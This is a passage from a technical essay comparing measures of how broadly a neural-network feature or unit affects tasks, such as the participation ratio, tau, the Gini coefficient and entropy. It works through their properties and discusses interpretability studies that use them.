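Tau and the Gini coefficient give conflicting results for profiles B and C, but they usually give similar results for genes. *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them across 18,234 human genes. They can still give conflicting results for individual genes, especially those with strong expression in one tissue and weak expression in many others. The high correlation also may not hold for features, whose importance profiles could have different shapes from gene expression profiles.

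*A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* found tau the best overall, with the Gini coefficient performing similarly. Simple counts also did well with a suitable threshold, but tended to miss some tissue-specific genes. The benchmark could compare the measures because geneticists have outside evidence, such as whether a gene's specificity is similar in humans and mice. There seems to be no comparable benchmark for breadth scores of features.

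### What happens when the profile changes

In the absence of outside evidence, one can ask how a measure ought to behave. Hurley and Rickard use six criteria, most of them from economics. In terms of a feature's importances, they are:

- **Robin Hood:** moving some importance from a larger effect to a smaller one, without reversing their order, makes the profile less concentrated.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every effect by the same positive number changes nothing.
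- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every effect makes an uneven profile less concentrated.
- **Cloning:** copying every task changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one effect is large enough, increasing it further makes the profile more concentrated.
- **Babies:** adding a task without an effect makes the profile more concentrated.

Of the fifteen measures compared, only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. Hoyer's measure fails only Cloning. The participation ratio is not one of the fifteen, but it meets every criterion except Cloning and Babies. Failing these two is reasonable for a measure that counts tasks.

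Hurley and Rickard's list includes √Σc² / Σc, which equals 1/√PR, but an algebra error leads them to classify it as failing Rising Tide. Adding 0.5 to each of the effects 1, 3 and 5, their test case, raises the participation ratio from 2.31 to 2.46 and lowers 1/√PR from 0.66 to 0.64, as the criterion requires. The same happens for any uneven profile, because adding a constant raises the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. It also follows from their correct finding that Hoyer's measure passes, since Hoyer's measure and 1/√PR always rise and fall together when the number of tasks is fixed.

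The criteria also give a reason not to square the effects before calculating the ratio. Hurley and Rickard show that kurtosis, which they define as Σc⁴ / (Σc²)², fails the Robin Hood criterion. Kurtosis in this form is the reciprocal of the participation ratio of the squared effects. For example, if three tasks have effects of 10, 3 and 1, and the last two change to 2 and 2, the effects become more equal. The ordinary participation ratio rises from 1.78 to 1.81, but the participation ratio of the squared effects falls from 1.20 to 1.16.

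Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* that their PQ index meets all six criteria, as the Gini coefficient does. The index has two adjustable parameters, p and q, and equals 1 − √(PR/T) when p = 1 and q = 2. Dividing the participation ratio by the number of tasks is therefore enough to meet all six criteria.

Diao and colleagues developed the index to decide how many weights they could remove from a network, but their proof also applies to tasks. With the same p and q, it implies that any group of tasks containing a fraction f of a feature's importance must have at least f² × PR members. For a feature with a participation ratio of 20, any group containing 90% of the importance must have at least 17 tasks, because 0.81 × 20 is 16.2. The number needed can be much larger than this bound. In profile C, the bound for 90% is three tasks,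 but nine are necessary.

In the table, M stands for 1/p_max. Larger values mean greater breadth in the first five rows and greater concentration in the rest. Multiplying every effect by the same positive number does not change any of the scores.

| Measure | Formula | B | C | Constant added to every effect | Every task copied | Unaffected task added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Number of non-zero effects | 3 | 10 | Broader if any effect was zero | Doubles | Same |
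| Order 1 | exp(−Σp ln p) | 3 | 5.66 | Broader | Doubles | Same |
| Order 2 (PR) | 1/Σp² | 3 | 3.31 | Broader | Doubles | Same |
| Infinite order (M) | 1/p_max | 3 | 1.9 | Broader | Doubles | Same |
| Treves–Rolls | PR/T | 0.30 | 0.33 | Broader | Same | Narrower |
| Vinje–Gallant | (T − PR)/(T − 1) | 0.78 | 0.74 | Broader | Slightly broader | Narrower |
| Hoyer | (√T − √PR)/(√T − 1) | 0.66 | 0.62 | Broader | Slightly broader | Narrower |
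| PQ index (p = 1, q = 2) | 1 − √(PR/T) | 0.45 | 0.42 | Broader | Same | Narrower |
| Tau | (T − M)/(T − 1) | 0.78 | 0.90 | Broader | Slightly broader | Narrower |
| Class selectivity | (T − M)/(T + M − 2) | 0.64 | 0.82 | Broader | Slightly broader | Narrower |
| Gini | From the sorted effects | 0.70 | 0.43 | Broader | Same | Narrower |

The responses to an added constant and to copied tasks apply to uneven profiles. A perfect specialist already scores the maximum of 1 on the Vinje–Gallant, Hoyer, tau and class selectivity scales, so adding an unaffected task can't raise its score.

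The table doesn't show that tau, class selectivity and the Hill number of infinite order fail the Robin Hood criterion. They don't change when importance moves between two effects other than the largest. The Hill number of order 0 also fails, because it ignores the sizes of the effects.

### Entropy scores for languages

Researchers have applied several of these measures to parts of neural networks, but usually to the parts' activity. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy to find neurons that specialise in a language. They recorded how often each neuron fired on text in each language, converted these rates into shares, and calculated the entropy of the shares. This score is the logarithm of the Hill number of order 1, and a low value means that the neuron fires mostly on text in a few languages.

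*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on fifteen languages. Like the participation ratio, entropy does not depend on a feature's overall firing rate. A feature that fired on a single English word in the whole dataset would have an entropy of zero, the most specific score possible.

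Andrylie and colleagues therefore added an activity threshold. A feature passed if, in at least one language, it fired on more than 10% of the tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads) and in at least 98% of the examples. They then assigned each remaining feature to every language in which its firing rate was at least half its highest rate. They called a feature language-specific if it was assigned to only one language. This procedure selected 540 of about two million features.

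The threshold removes rare coincidences, but it also removes rarely firing features for a particular word or grammatical form in a single language. Used alone, the half-of-maximum rule would label a feature English-specific if it fired on 60% of English tokens and 29% of tokens in each of the other fourteen languages, even though the exponential of the feature's entropy is 14.6 effective languages out of 15.

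Andrylie and colleagues also tested the features' causal effects. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. However, they suppressed several features at once, so the result supports the selected features only as a group.

*From Heads to Neurons* found that activation entropy was much worse than causal contribution at identifying important neurons. Masking the top 1% of neurons by activation entropy lowered average performance over four tasks by 3.6% in one model and 0.5% in the other. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.2% and 2.0%, and masking neurons chosen for their causal contributions lowered it by 18.4% and 21.9%. In three of the eight combinations of model and task, masking the high-entropy neurons improved performance.

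### Counting tasks above a cut-off

The simplest measure of breadth is a count. Hurley and Rickard consider a count of non-zero entries completely inappropriate for noisy data, and a count of entries above a cut-off depends on the cut-off chosen. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* handles this by reporting both the number of units that fire more than four spikes in response to an image and the Treves–Rolls measure, which needs no cut-off.

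*From Heads to Neurons* sorts neurons by how many of the four tasks they rank in the top 1% for, which is also a count above a cut-off. Because the cut-off is based on rank, every task's list has the same number of neurons. If one task depends on a handful of neurons and another on thousands, the first task's list will consist mostly of neurons that hardly affect it, and overlaps between the two lists will be hard to interpret. Chance overlaps should be rare, though, because if the four lists were independent, only about 6 in 10,000 neurons would appear on two or more.

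The paper then masks groups of neurons according to which tasks share them. Masking neurons shared by two tasks generally did more damage than masking neurons specific to one, except in image captioning. However, the main comparison shows only the most damaging pair for each task. Picking the largest of several results favours the shared neurons, even if they are no more important on average than the task-specific ones.

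Counts can also make features look general when every feature passes the cut-off. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained an SAE on the internal messages that one model sends to another while they solve problems together. Only 50 of its 4,096 features fired. For each of nine benchmarks, they listed the features that fired at least once, then compared each pair of lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.906, which looks like strong evidence of shared features.

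Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may have inflated this figure. Each list combines many messages and includes any feature that fires at least once. If every benchmark used 47 or 48 of the 50 features, chosen at random, the average similarity would also be about 0.9. The small number of active features may itself come from a failure in training the SAE. Wu and Zhu recommend weighting features by how often they fire and comparing the result with random lists of the same size.

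### Measures based on many ablations

Removing one unit at a time can miss units that have backups. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) address this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among players. They restore a network's units one by one in a random order, record how much each one changes performance, and average these changes over many orders. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, single ablation gives both zero importance, but Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

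Dixit and colleagues square the contributions of all neurons to a task, convert the squares into shares, and divide the entropy of those shares by its maximum, ln N for N neurons. The result measures how many neurons a task uses, so it describes a column of the importance table. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which is usually a plain stroke.

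The index depends partly on network size, so its fall as the networks grew doesn't prove that larger networks used fewer neurons. If exactly 50 neurons contributed equally, the index would be 1 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.74 in a network of 200. The comparison between training methods is more convincing because Dixit and colleagues confirmed it by removing neurons. In networks of 200 neurons trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 most important neurons reduced accuracy to chance. In networks trained without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the same removal.

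They also applied Shapley values to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight subnetworks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. They estimated how much each of the 256 experts contributes to nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and factual knowledge. These estimates form a table of each expert's causal contribution to each task, which is the kind of data needed to compute a participation ratio over tasks.

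Dixit and colleagues summarised this table with correlations between tasks. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for all nine tasks. In later layers, tasks within a domain still relied on similar experts, but tasks from different domains did not. A participation ratio for each expert would show whether this pattern comes from individual generalists and specialists. The calculation would have to treat negative contributions separately and put the tasks on a common scale. Such a table is also slow to produce, since analysing only 256 units took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

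Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, studied a much smaller network that answers 36 kinds of question about animals. The network uses 24 units to represent which kind it should answer. Nam and colleagues tested all of the more than 16 million combinations of these units and gave more weight to those with which the network performed well.

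One measure bases a unit's importance for a task on how often the successful combinations leave the unit intact. If they leave it intact half of the time, the unit makes no difference and its importance is 0. If they always leave it intact or always remove it, its importance is 1. Harmful units can therefore score as high as helpful ones, as they do when a researcher takes absolute values of ablation effects.

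Nam and colleagues measured a unit's task specificity as the percentage by which knowing the unit's state reduces the entropy over which task the network is performing. Single units typically reduced it by about 4.2%, while complete combinations of units reduced it by 82.6%. They conclude that the network represents tasks through groups of units, and that individual units contribute to many tasks.

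The low score for single units is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems. Suppose that one task requires a unit and the other 35 work equally well with or without it. Successful combinations leave the unit intact every time for the first task and half the time for each of the others. If all tasks are equally likely beforehand, knowing that the unit is intact makes the first task only twice as likely as any other, 5.4% against 2.7%. The unit would therefore score only 0.3%, even though just one task requires it. A unit that makes no difference to any task would score 0, the same as one that all tasks require. The score therefore needs to be read together with the unit's importance for each task.

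### Links between groups of nodes

Network scientists use a close relative of the participation ratio, called the participation coefficient, to describe how a node's links are divided among modules, which are groups of nodes. If k_s of a node's k links lead to module s, its participation coefficient is 1 − Σ(k_s/k)². The sum of squared shares is 1/PR, so the coefficient equals 1 − 1/PR.

The coefficient is unreliable for nodes with few links. A node with one link always scores 0, and a node with two links can't score above 0.5, while a node with many links to ten modules can reach 0.9. A low score may therefore reflect only a small number of links. Similarly, a feature that fires only a few times in a sample can't appear to drive many tasks.

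### Choosing a measure

The most direct way to measure how many tasks would noticeably suffer without a feature is to count the tasks where removing it causes a loss above a cut-off. The cut-off should be the smallest loss that matters in practice, chosen before the experiment and well above the noise floor. Unlike the other measures, this count depends on the absolute size of the effects, so a feature with only tiny effects scores 0.

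The largest share measures how much a feature depends on its main task. On a fixed task set, tau and the class selectivity index contain the same information as the largest share but are harder to interpret. None of the three shows whether the remaining importance falls on one other task or many.

The main choices for measuring how importance is spread over all affected tasks are the exponential of the entropy (order 1) and the participation ratio (order 2). The exponential of the entropy reflects small effects more fully and suits precise measurements. The participation ratio suits noisier data, although it still needs a noise check. The Gini coefficient and PR/T instead measure how unequal the effects are across all the tasks the researcher tested.

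Language activation probability entropy shows where a feature fires, so it is useful for finding candidates before any ablation. Dixit and colleagues' index is useful for measuring how many units a task needs. Neither can replace the participation ratio, which measures how many tasks one unit drives.
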